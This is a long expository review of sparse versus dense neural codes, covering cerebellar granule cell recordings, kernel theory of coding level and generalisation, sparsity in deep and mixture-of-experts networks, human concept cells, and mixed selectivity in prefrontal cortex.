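Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, trained mice to expect a puff of air to the eye after a flash or a light touch to the whiskers. By the end of training, the mice blinked in advance on 73% of trials. The activity of 64% of the imaged granule cells correlated with the learned blink from trial to trial. The software recognised only about 31% of the granule cells in view, so the true share could be as low as about a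 fifth if none of the others took part, which is still far more than Marr and Albus expected.

The cells were also highly redundant. Giovannucci and colleagues added up the information that each cell carried about the size of the blink and divided the total by the information in the whole group. The result would be 1 if every cell contributed something different, but the median was 12. In cells that followed the blink fairly closely, activity began about 68 milliseconds before the eyelid moved, so it can't have been only sensory feedback from the movement. It may be a copy of the motor command. The areas studied may have had more active cells than usual, because the researchers chose areas where average fluorescence rose by more than 20% in response to the flash or touch.

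*Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward* (Wagner, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that 85% of 561 granule cells changed their activity significantly during a task in which mice pushed a handle to receive sugar water. The software detected cells by their activity and missed silent ones, so 85% is not the share of all granule cells. Different cells also peaked at different times, so it is not a coding level either. For example, 8.9% were active while the mouse waited for the reward, and another 12.3% responded when the reward did not arrive.

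The zebrafish results avoid the problem of missing silent cells. Zebrafish larvae are small and translucent, and the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology's *Live from the cerebellum, the center for sensory-motor integration* describes this work as the first recording of all the granule cells in an awake, behaving vertebrate. In *Sensorimotor Representations in Cerebellar Granule Cells in Larval Zebrafish Are Dense*, Knogler, Markov and colleagues (2017) exposed the larvae to flashes, moving stripes and mild electric shocks. In an average fish, more than half of all granule cells had a peak fluorescence at least 150% above baseline.

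That figure also doesn't show how many cells respond at once, because it uses each cell's highest response in the whole series of stimuli. Most V1 neurons in Yoshida and Ohki's mice responded to at least one image, but very few responded to any given one. The better evidence for density is that most of the zebrafish cells had one of a few types of response. When Knogler and colleagues sorted 12,283 cells from 16 fish into seven groups by their activity, the average group contained about 14% of the cells. If most of the cells in such a group respond together, they alone exceed Marr's limit.

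Another zebrafish study found a lower but still substantial figure. In *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) recorded 543 granule cells while larvae followed moving stripes with their eyes. The activity of 187 of them (34%) closely fitted a model of responses to the stripes' movement. Some of these cells became more active and others less.

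### Doubts about the recordings

Calcium signals outlast the spikes that cause them. With the dye that Sylvester and colleagues used, more than a third of the signal remained 1.7 seconds after a burst of activity, so cells that fired at different moments could seem active together. The indicator in the mouse studies was faster, but Giovannucci and colleagues captured an image only every 64 or 256 milliseconds in some sessions. They acknowledge that whether the activity counts as dense depends on how close in time cells must fire to count as active together.

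Sudhakar, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs*, simulated a network in which about half the cells in a strongly stimulated patch fired within 100 milliseconds. If those spikes came at random times, about 29% of the cells would fire in any 50 milliseconds and 0.7% in any one millisecond. The right window for measuring the coding level depends on how long a Purkinje cell adds up its inputs.

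Light from one cell can also leak into a neighbour's signal, which would make granule cells look more active and more alike. Giovannucci and colleagues used software to separate overlapping signals, but Giovannucci told PsyPost that this was difficult. To support their method, they showed in slices of brain tissue that fluorescence rose steadily with the number of spikes. The signals in running mice were about as large as these tests predicted. Knogler and colleagues also measured spikes directly in a few cells and found the same main types of response.

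Henrik Jörntell's group at Lund University has recorded granule cells in cats with fine electrodes, which detect individual spikes. For *Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract* (Geborek, Spanne and colleagues, 2013), the group electrically stimulated one pathway from the spinal cord and recorded from 164 granule cells. Most did not respond, while a few responded strongly. This sparse response may not show how granule cells behave normally, because the stimulus activated only one of many pathways to the cerebellum and the cats could not behave normally after surgery had disconnected the upper brain.

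Earlier work by Jörntell and colleagues also challenges the Marr-Albus theory. As Sudhakar and colleagues summarise it, granule cells in one part of the cat cerebellum each receive several inputs of the same type from the same area of the body. Such a cell doesn't represent a combination of different kinds of input, but may pick out a weak signal from noise. A touch to that area of the body should activate many of these cells at once. However, Xie and colleagues point to more recent studies in which single granule cells receive several kinds of input.

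The density may also depend on what the animal is doing. Hull (2020) notes in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* that most of the dense activity appeared during complex behaviour, when the cerebellum receives many sensory and motor signals at once. Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study of mice by Fleming and colleagues, who found that responses to sensory stimuli were sparse after they accounted for activity related to movement. When Fleming and colleagues stopped neighbouring Golgi cells from inhibiting granule cells, activity became denser and the mice did worse at eyeblink learning. This is similar to blocking APL in flies. Giovannucci and colleagues recorded dense activity during eyeblink learning, but making the activity even denser can impair that learning.

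Later studies suggest that the active cells change over time. Knogler and colleagues saw no such pattern in the responses to stimuli of different lengths, but a later zebrafish study, *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network*, reports activity that was patterned over many seconds. In *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*, Garcia-Garcia, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that many granule cells in mice gradually became more active as a reward approached, but at different rates. Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, found that many cells stayed active throughout the wait, even when the reward was dopamine released directly into the brain instead of a drink. Such sustained activity is hard to explain as an effect of slow calcium signals.

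Together, these recordings are good evidence that far more than 1% of granule cells can be active within a fraction of a second. They don't establish a single coding level for the cerebellum or show whether dense activity is useful.

### The case against sparse coding

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, had already argued that neuroscientists were too ready to see only advantages in sparse coding. They consider poorer generalisation its most serious drawback. Jörntell put this strongly in Lund University's *Researchers question what happens in the brain when we think*, saying that a brain with sparse coding could learn only what happened on a specific occasion. That is true of a fully local code, in which situations share no active cells, but sparse codes can still overlap for similar situations. How well they generalise depends on how quickly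 the overlap falls as situations become less alike.

Spanne and Jörntell also argue that silent synapses and inhibitory interneurons can provide the fast learning and large memory capacity usually credited to sparse coding. A silent synapse is a connection with no measurable effect on the receiving cell. Suppose situation A activates granule cells 1, 2 and 3, and situation B activates cells 2, 3 and 4. The two patterns share most of their active cells, but a Purkinje cell can respond only to A if its connection from cell 1 works and its connections from the other three are silent.

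Inhibition helps when one pattern contains another. If A activates cells 1 and 2, and B activates cells 1, 2 and 3, then excitatory connections alone can never produce a larger response to A than to B. An inhibitory interneuron driven by cell 3 can cancel the response to B. This problem doesn't arise in a sparse code with a fixed number of active cells, because one pattern can never contain another.

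These examples show that a readout can separate overlapping patterns, but not how quickly it would learn the right connections. But silent synapses seem compatible with dense codes. When Xie and colleagues allowed only excitatory connections to their model Purkinje cell, a large fraction of them were silent after learning, whatever the coding level.

### Overlap as a measure of what transfers

Xie and colleagues worked out how much generalisation a sparse code loses, and for which tasks the loss matters. Their model of the granule cells is

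h(x) = max(0, Jx − θ)

Here x is a short list of numbers describing the situation, such as the angles of an arm's joints, and h is the list of granule cell activities. The weights J are random and fixed. Every cell has the same threshold θ, and raising it lowers the coding level. Learning changes only the readout, which represents the Purkinje cell.

For a readout of this kind, everything about the granule cell layer that affects generalisation is contained in its "kernel", which measures how much the responses to two inputs overlap:

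K(x, x′) = (1/M) h(x) · h(x′)

M is the number of granule cells, and the dot means multiplying the two activities of each cell and adding up the products.

A small example shows how the threshold changes this overlap. Suppose each input is a direction on a circle, and 12 units have preferred directions every 30° from 0°. The drive to a unit is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction. The table compares the response to an input at 15° with the responses to inputs at 45° and 75°, which are 30° and 60° away. It gives each overlap as a fraction of the 15° response's overlap with itself, so identical responses would score 1.

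| Threshold | Active units per input | Units shared, 30° apart | Units shared, 60° apart | Overlap, 30° apart | Overlap, 60° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.8 cuts the number of active units to a third, but inputs 60° apart go from sharing four active units to sharing none.

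If a readout learns to output 1 for the input at 15°, using the smallest weights that work, its output for any other input equals the overlap in the table. At 75°, it outputs 0.62 with the low threshold and 0 with the high one. When the correct answer changes slowly with direction, 0.62 is a sensible guess, while 0 makes no use of what the readout has learned. But if the correct answers at 15° and 75° are unrelated, any transfer between them is a mistake.

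Overlap also makes it harder to give neighbouring inputs different answers. To output 1 for the input at 15° and −1 for the one at 45°, the readout must magnify the difference between the two responses. If all responses are scaled to the same length, the factor is about 9 at a threshold of 0, but only 2 at a threshold of 0.8. Magnifying the difference also magnifies any noise in the units.

### Slowly and quickly varying functions

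To apply this reasoning to any task, Xie and colleagues split the function that the readout has to learn into components that vary at different rates. On a circle, these are waves that rise and fall once, twice, three times and so on over a full turn. In more dimensions, they are the equivalent waves on a sphere. The kernel splits into the same components:

K(x, x′) = Σ λₐ ψₐ(x) ψₐ(x′)

Each ψₐ is one wave, and its eigenvalue λₐ measures how strongly the granule cell layer represents it. If the target function contains an amount cₐ of each wave, the expected error on new inputs is

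Error = C₁ Σ (cₐ / (C₂ + λₐ))²

Because C₁ and C₂ are the same for every wave, waves with large eigenvalues add little to the error. A network therefore learns well when its largest eigenvalues belong to the waves that make up most of the target.

The threshold changes the balance between slow and fast waves. In the circle example, with a very large number of evenly spaced units, the eigenvalue of the four-cycle wave is 0.7% of that of the one-cycle wave when the threshold is 0, and 25% when it is 0.8. A sparse code therefore gives more weight to functions that vary quickly than a dense code does, since a dense code favours those that vary slowly.

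This also explains why the dimension of the code, the measure that Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used for the fly, isn't enough on its own. Dimension rises as the coding level falls, so if more dimensions always helped, the sparser code would perform better on every task.

### The best coding level for each task

In one set of simulations, Xie and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 random inputs to two categories and tested the readout on slightly noisy versions of the same inputs. Most earlier theories used this type of task. The best coding level was always below 0.1, regardless of the number of inputs, the amount of noise or the number of task variables. Nearby inputs in different categories would require a function that varies very quickly. One input's category also gives no information about another's, so the readout gains nothing from overlap between their representations.

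In another set, the readout learned smooth functions of three variables from 30 examples. A setting called the length scale determined how far apart inputs could be and still have similar answers. With a length scale of 1, the answers to inputs 60° apart have a correlation of 0.61, close to the overlap of 0.62 that a threshold of 0 gives in the circle example. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.14, so a higher threshold suits it better. As expected, the best coding level was much higher for slowly varying functions than for quickly varying ones. The difference was greatest when there were few examples, because the readout then relies more on transfer.

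Xie and colleagues also modelled four tasks that real animals perform:

| System | What the readout learns | Effect of coding level |
|---|---|---|
| Fly mushroom body | Whether each of many random odours is good or bad | Best below 0.1 |
| Arm control | Where the hand will be in 0.2 seconds | Best at a much higher level than for random categories |
| Electric fish | To cancel the signals that the fish's own electric pulses cause | Improves up to a fairly high level, then changes little |
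| Eye reflex | To match eye movements to head movements | Good over a broad range |

The result for odours agrees with the 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells that respond in real flies. For the arm, the model received six inputs: the angle, speed and turning force at each of two joints. A small change in any input moves the hand only slightly, so the target function is smooth. The eye reflex is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps vision steady by turning the eyes in the opposite direction to the head. The target in that model depends only on head speed and consists of two straight lines that meet at a bend. A sparse code was good enough for this task but not necessary.

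The theory can be compared most closely with measurements in electric fish, because researchers had already built a detailed model of their granule cells. The coding level estimated from the cells' physical properties was close to the point where denser activity stopped helping much. For the mammalian cerebellum, the theory predicts only that activity should be denser in regions that control smooth movement than in regions that sort stimuli into categories.

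The best wiring hardly depended on the task, unlike the best coding level. A small number of inputs per granule cell worked well for all the smooth functions tested, and networks with four inputs per cell performed almost as well as fully connected ones. This was true only if each mossy fibre carried a mixture of task variables, and sparse wiring made performance much worse when each fibre carried just one. A cerebellum with the same wiring throughout could therefore suit different tasks by adjusting the thresholds of its granule cells, for example through inhibition by Golgi cells.

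### Assumptions behind these results

The theory assumes that the input weights are fixed and random and that the Purkinje cell finds the best possible readout. Real Purkinje cells may do worse, but when Xie and colleagues used a more realistic learning rule, in which climbing fibres signal errors one example at a time, the best coding level still depended on the task. The theory also assumes an extremely large granule cell layer, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

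The simulations cover coding levels below 0.5. In the model, a code with 80% of cells active generally performs about as well as one with 20% active, but Xie and colleagues rule out the denser code because it would use more energy and experiments rarely find such codes.

The theory was also partly a response to the recordings of dense activity, so those recordings are weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be to lower the coding level during a smooth motor task, which the theory predicts would make learning worse. The fly experiments and the blocking of Golgi cells both raised the coding level in tasks where the theory favours sparse activity, so they test only its prediction for those tasks.

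### Sparse layers in deeper networks

The cerebellum has a single expansion layer, but most artificial networks have many. Chun and Lee used the same mathematics to study networks of any depth. The weights in every hidden layer are random and fixed, and a threshold that adjusts to each input keeps a set fraction of rectifiers active. Again, only the readout learns. They made the layers infinitely wide so they could calculate the best readout exactly from the kernel.

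They tested coding levels up to 0.5 at different depths, on datasets including the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares three networks: the best one with half its units active, a sparser one with matching accuracy, and one with half its units active but only as deep as the sparser one.

| Dataset and training images | Half active, best depth | Sparse, similar accuracy | Half active, same depth as sparse |
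|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 93.0% (5 layers) | 93.0% (1 layer, 14% active) | 92.3% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.5% (3 layers) | 97.5% (1 layer, 9% active) | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 38.1% (18 layers) | 38.1% (2 layers, 1% active) | 31.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 50.2% (18 layers) | 50.2% (3 layers, 9% active) | 46.2% |

At shallow depths, sparsity improved accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points. But a dense network could do equally well with more layers, so the advantage of sparsity here was needing fewer layers. When sparse networks became too deep, their accuracy dropped abruptly.

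This is because every layer changes the similarity between inputs, and the changes build up. In a network with half of its units active, each layer makes responses more alike. Two inputs with a similarity of 0 produce responses with a similarity of 0.32 after one layer and 0.74 after five. This change is slow enough that differences between close and distant inputs remain for many layers. Sparser layers separate inputs more strongly, and after several of them, every pair of different inputs has almost the same similarity, however alike the two were at first. The readout then can't distinguish the training examples that a new image resembles from the others.

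The deep sparse network represents low-frequency and high-frequency components about equally. Chun and Lee found that the best networks moderately favoured low-frequency components. Either a single sparse layer or a stack of dense layers can produce this moderate preference.

### Networks that learn their features

Both theories may fail for networks that train their hidden layers, because training changes the kernel. With random weights, the hidden layer's responses to two photographs overlap only as far as their pixels are alike. A trained layer can give overlapping responses to two photographs of cats with few pixels in common, and separate responses to a cat and a dog in the same pose. Overlap can then reflect the categories the network has to learn, whether the coding level is high or low. Random features miss much of what trained networks learn, as their low scores on CIFAR-10 show,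 where the best trained networks exceed 99%. Chun and Lee leave the effect of sparsity on learned representations to future work.

Trained transformers seem to contradict the rule that deep networks need dense activity. In Li and colleagues' 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their hidden units active. But transformers also differ from Chun and Lee's networks in that each feed-forward block adds its output to its dense input. Information about similarity can therefore bypass the sparse units instead of passing through one sparse layer after another.

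The dependence on the task may carry over better. Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser mixture-of-experts models were better at recalling facts, while denser ones were better at mathematics once each token received enough computation. Facts are somewhat like random categories, because knowing one person's birthplace does little to help predict another's, whereas a method for solving one mathematics problem often works for the next. If experts that handle many different inputs share more of what they learn across those inputs, denser models should do better on tasks where such sharing helps. This is only an analogy, since those models learn their features and routing. Nakamura and colleagues instead attribute the results to computation per token and training data per expert, which could explain them without the analogy.

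## Concept cells in the human temporal lobe and mixed responses in prefrontal cortex

In models of the cerebellum, sparse codes worked better for unrelated categories and denser codes for smooth movements. The medial temporal lobe and the prefrontal cortex seem to differ in a similar way. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, is essential for forming new memories, and some of its neurons respond to one person or place and almost nothing else. The prefrontal cortex helps animals follow rules and make decisions. Many of its neurons take part in the same task, and a typical one responds to several aspects of the task at once.

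### Neurons that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can pick up spikes from nearby neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Later they showed three to eight views of whatever had evoked a response.

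Of 993 units (single neurons or small groups), 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these 132 responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One hippocampal neuron fired for all seven photographs showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but hardly at all for other people or for Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

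A written name looks nothing like a face, so shared visual features can't explain these responses. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Its activity matched what the patient thought the building was. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded both to a person or object and to the written name.

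Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. A 2026 study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name. This share is higher than in 2005, but the 2026 study started with a more selective group. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a decoder can use such neurons to identify the person in a picture, but usually not the specific picture of that person.

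### How many neurons respond to one concept

These findings revived the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that represents one person and is the only neuron to do so, which would be a local code. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this reading of their data. Some units responded to two people, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny share of the concepts a patient knows. If each cell responded to a single concept, the researchers would have been very lucky to find that concept so quickly.

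In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. Let a be the fraction of all concepts to which a neuron responds. If it responds to r of S pictures, and every value of a was equally plausible beforehand, the plausibility of each value is now proportional to

aʳ(1 − a)^(S − r)

They extended this formula to neurons recorded together and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. The average estimate was 0.54%. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so about 5 million would respond to a typical concept. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

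A neuron that responds to that many concepts can easily look like a grandmother cell. If it responds to 100 out of 20,000 and a researcher tests 90 at random, there is a 64% chance that it responds to none and a 29% chance that it responds to exactly one. About four in five of the neurons that respond at all will respond to only one. If every neuron responded to just one of the 20,000 concepts, we would expect four or five of the 993 units in the 2005 study to respond to the 90 pictures, but 132 did. The researchers did favour familiar subjects, but that choice would have to raise the number about thirtyfold to explain the difference.

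The estimate of 0.54% is rough. It treats responses as on or off and assumes that all neurons are equally selective. At 0.54%, about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session should have responded to at least one picture, but only about eight did. The number of pictures that evoked a response was still close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), so a minority of the neurons probably produce a disproportionate share of the responses. Lowering the threshold for a response raises the estimate to 1.2%, but most neurons near an electrode never fire during a session, and including them would lower the estimate.

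*An extension of the localist representation theory* still argues that the brain uses grandmother cells. One of its examples is a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the test. However, a neuron that responds to 100 concepts would usually produce the same result in such a test.

When a concept cell responds to more than one concept, the concepts may be related. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series. If related concepts share neurons, some of what a person learns about one can carry over to another. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) found evidence of such structure across a population of neurons in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of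 human single neurons*. They recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the neural responses to some of the images could also categorize images they had not been trained on.

### Memories of single events

Concept cells respond to things a person has known for a long time. Theories of the hippocampus, starting with Marr's in 1971, are more about episodic memories, which are memories of particular events. A person forms these quickly, often after a single experience, and they shouldn't overwrite one another. The theories therefore predict that each event activates a small, mostly separate set of neurons.

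Wixted, Squire and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse and distributed coding of episodic memory in neurons*, tested whether memories are coded sparsely. Nine patients studied 32 words and then had to pick them out from 32 new ones. If every neuron contributes a little to every memory, nearly all responses to studied words should be slightly stronger than responses to new words. If the code is sparse, most should be no different and a few should be much stronger.

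The results fitted the sparse code. The 34 single neurons and 32 studied words gave 1,088 responses, of which about 30 (2.8%) were unusually strong. These involved 22 neurons and 20 words, so they did not come from a few cells that responded strongly to every word. Only one of the 34 neurons distinguished studied words from new ones in its average response, which may be why earlier studies missed the signal. Even the strong responses were modest, with an average rise from 2.3 to 4.1 spikes per 0.8 seconds. New words also evoked some high spike counts, so 2.8% is not an exact measure of how many responses carried a memory.

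*Coding of episodic memory in the human hippocampus* (Wixted, Goldinger and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 243 single neurons from 20 patients, who saw a stream of words and judged whether each had appeared before. Repeated words again evoked strong responses in fewer than 2.5% of recordings, though only in the left hippocampus. The remaining responses were slightly weaker than those to new words. Wixted and colleagues suggest that strongly active neurons suppress competing neurons. However, average firing was about the same for new and repeated words, so a few stronger responses had to be offset by weaker ones. The analysis also pooled responses from different patients, so it can't show that one neuron's firing suppressed another's.

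A later test on another group's data gave weaker support. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, analysed 736 hippocampal neurons from 55 people who had studied pictures. They measured the skewness of the responses, which is higher when a few are far above the rest. In the hippocampus, skewness was 4.17 for studied pictures and 3.05 for new ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.070). The amygdala, a neighbouring region, showed no such difference, and the contrast between the two regions was just significant (p = 0.049).

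The signal was clearer for pairs of neurons and pictures in which the neuron's firing had risen when the person first studied the picture (skewness = 6.79, p = 0.004). Tallman and colleagues link this to the idea that neurons more active during learning are more likely to become part of the memory. A concept cell could produce the same result without any memory of the event, because it would fire each time its preferred picture appeared. But the amygdala also has concept cells and showed no such effect, which counts against this explanation.

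Another recent study, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, found much broader participation. It used a model to decode which of five picture categories each of 24 patients was remembering, and only about 19% to 28% of neurons contributed nothing to a given category. This shows that information about categories is spread beyond a few specialised cells. It doesn't rule out a sparse code for individual memories, because a category covers many items and the model counts even small contributions.

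It is also unclear how much the codes for different events overlap. Tallman and colleagues describe a rival theory in which people build memories of events from shared concept cells. Two meetings with the same friend would then activate some of the same neurons, whereas the older theories predict little overlap. The sleep study fits the rival theory in one respect: the reactivation of concept cells reflected the contents of a story, not the order of its events.

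### Why mixed responses are useful

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on more than one variable. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found many such neurons in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, and the researchers tested their memory in two ways. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations of the objects, their order and the type of test.

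A neuron's mixing is linear if it adds up the effects of two variables, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. To see why the difference matters, suppose a monkey sees object A or B under rule 1 or 2. It should press left for A under rule 1 and for B under rule 2, and right in the other two cases. The table gives invented firing rates for four neurons.

| Condition | Correct response | Object neuron | Rule neuron | Linear mixture | Nonlinear mixture |
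|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule 1 | Left | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| A, rule 2 | Right | 4 | 11 | 15 | 6 |
| B, rule 1 | Right | 12 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| B, rule 2 | Left | 12 | 11 | 23 | 18 |

This is the XOR problem again. The first three neurons carry only the object, the rule and the sum of the two, so a linear readout of them can't solve the task.

The readout can solve the task if it also receives input from the nonlinear neuron. Subtracting the object and rule neurons' rates from the nonlinear neuron's rate gives −5 in both "left" conditions and −9 in both "right" ones, so a threshold of −7 separates them. The nonlinear neuron adds a dimension to the code, whereas an artificial network with superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. The gap between −5 and −9 is small and depends on three noisy neurons, so a real readout would probably need many neurons that combine object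 and rule in different ways.

The nonlinear neuron's firing rate is hard to interpret on its own, since 6 and 8 spikes per second would be difficult to tell apart. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that a mixed neuron's activity is unambiguous only when read together with that of other neurons. Rigotti and colleagues could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect.

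They also estimated the code's dimensionality by counting the ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly but fell sharply on error trials. A decoder could still identify the objects on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply failed to encode them.

A 2023 study of mice, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found a similar change. The mice had to combine two cues according to an XOR rule. In retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. Neither study manipulated the mixing, so a lapse in attention could have caused both the errors and the change in the code. However, the mice completed error trials in about the usual time, which suggests they were still engaged in the task.

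Some apparent mixing comes from correlations in an animal's behaviour. If an animal always runs fast in one corner, a neuron that responds only to speed will also seem to respond to place. *INTENSE* (2026) attributes about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in a set of hippocampal recordings to such correlations. After correcting for them, it found that most neurons carried information about a single variable. These correlations are less of a problem in Rigotti and colleagues' task, where the experimenters chose the objects and the type of test.

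### The best coding level for mixed neurons

Mixed neurons can be sparse or dense. A cell that fires only for object B under rule 2, for example, is both highly selective and nonlinearly mixed. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) examines how often mixed neurons should fire.

In the model, a separate group of neurons represents each variable and connects randomly to a layer of mixed units. Each unit switches on if its total input exceeds a threshold. A linear readout must be able to produce different outputs for combinations that share a variable (discrimination), and it must produce the same output for noisy versions of one combination (generalisation).

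The table shows how the threshold affects both jobs. It extends the earlier bell-curve examples, using a correlation of 0.5 between two combinations that share one of two variables and 0.9 between a combination and its noisy version.

| Coding level | Active units shared by two combinations | Active units shared with a noisy version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 86% | 19 points |
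| 10% | 32% | 69% | 37 points |
| 1% | 13% | 54% | 41 points |

A dense code makes noisy versions of a combination easy to recognise, but it also gives different combinations similar representations. Lowering the coding level to 10% nearly doubles the gap between the overlap for noisy versions of the same combination and the overlap for different combinations. Lowering it further to 1% widens the gap by only four more points and leaves the readout with a tenth as many active units, so the failure of any one of them matters more.

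Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level depended on the task but was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they analysed. This is near the upper end of the range that Xie and colleagues later found for random categories.

Their result assumes random connections. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) showed that if the connections instead reflect how the inputs cluster, a very sparse code can reduce noise and unwanted overlap. Concept cells seem to have this advantage, because they respond in much the same way to very different photographs of one person. The coding level of concept cells can therefore be well below 10% without making recognition unreliable.

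### Single episodes and flexible decisions

Memory for episodes needs a large capacity and protection against overwriting. A person has thousands of experiences, many of them similar, and may have only one chance to store each. In the associative memories described earlier, both requirements favour very sparse codes. Such codes generalise less well, but this may be acceptable if other parts of the brain learn what different events have in common.

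A flexible decision usually involves fewer variables, but the correct response to a combination of them may change between tasks. If the code already separates the combinations, the brain can learn a new rule by changing only the readout, though separating them too strongly would weaken generalisation. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes disentangled codes as a compromise between high-dimensional codes, which are flexible but generalise poorly, and one-dimensional codes, which generalise well but are inflexible. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) similarly contrasts random mixing with neurons that represent only what the current task requires.

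How much the two brain areas differ is uncertain because researchers have measured them differently. Fusi and colleagues report that about 40% of sampled prefrontal neurons respond to some part of a demanding task. The coding level, which is the share active in any one condition, could be much lower. Coding levels also depend on the set of conditions tested. At the 10% level that Barak and colleagues recommend, a prefrontal neuron would respond to two or three of Rigotti and colleagues' 24 conditions, whereas a concept cell at 0.54% would respond to at least 50 concepts.
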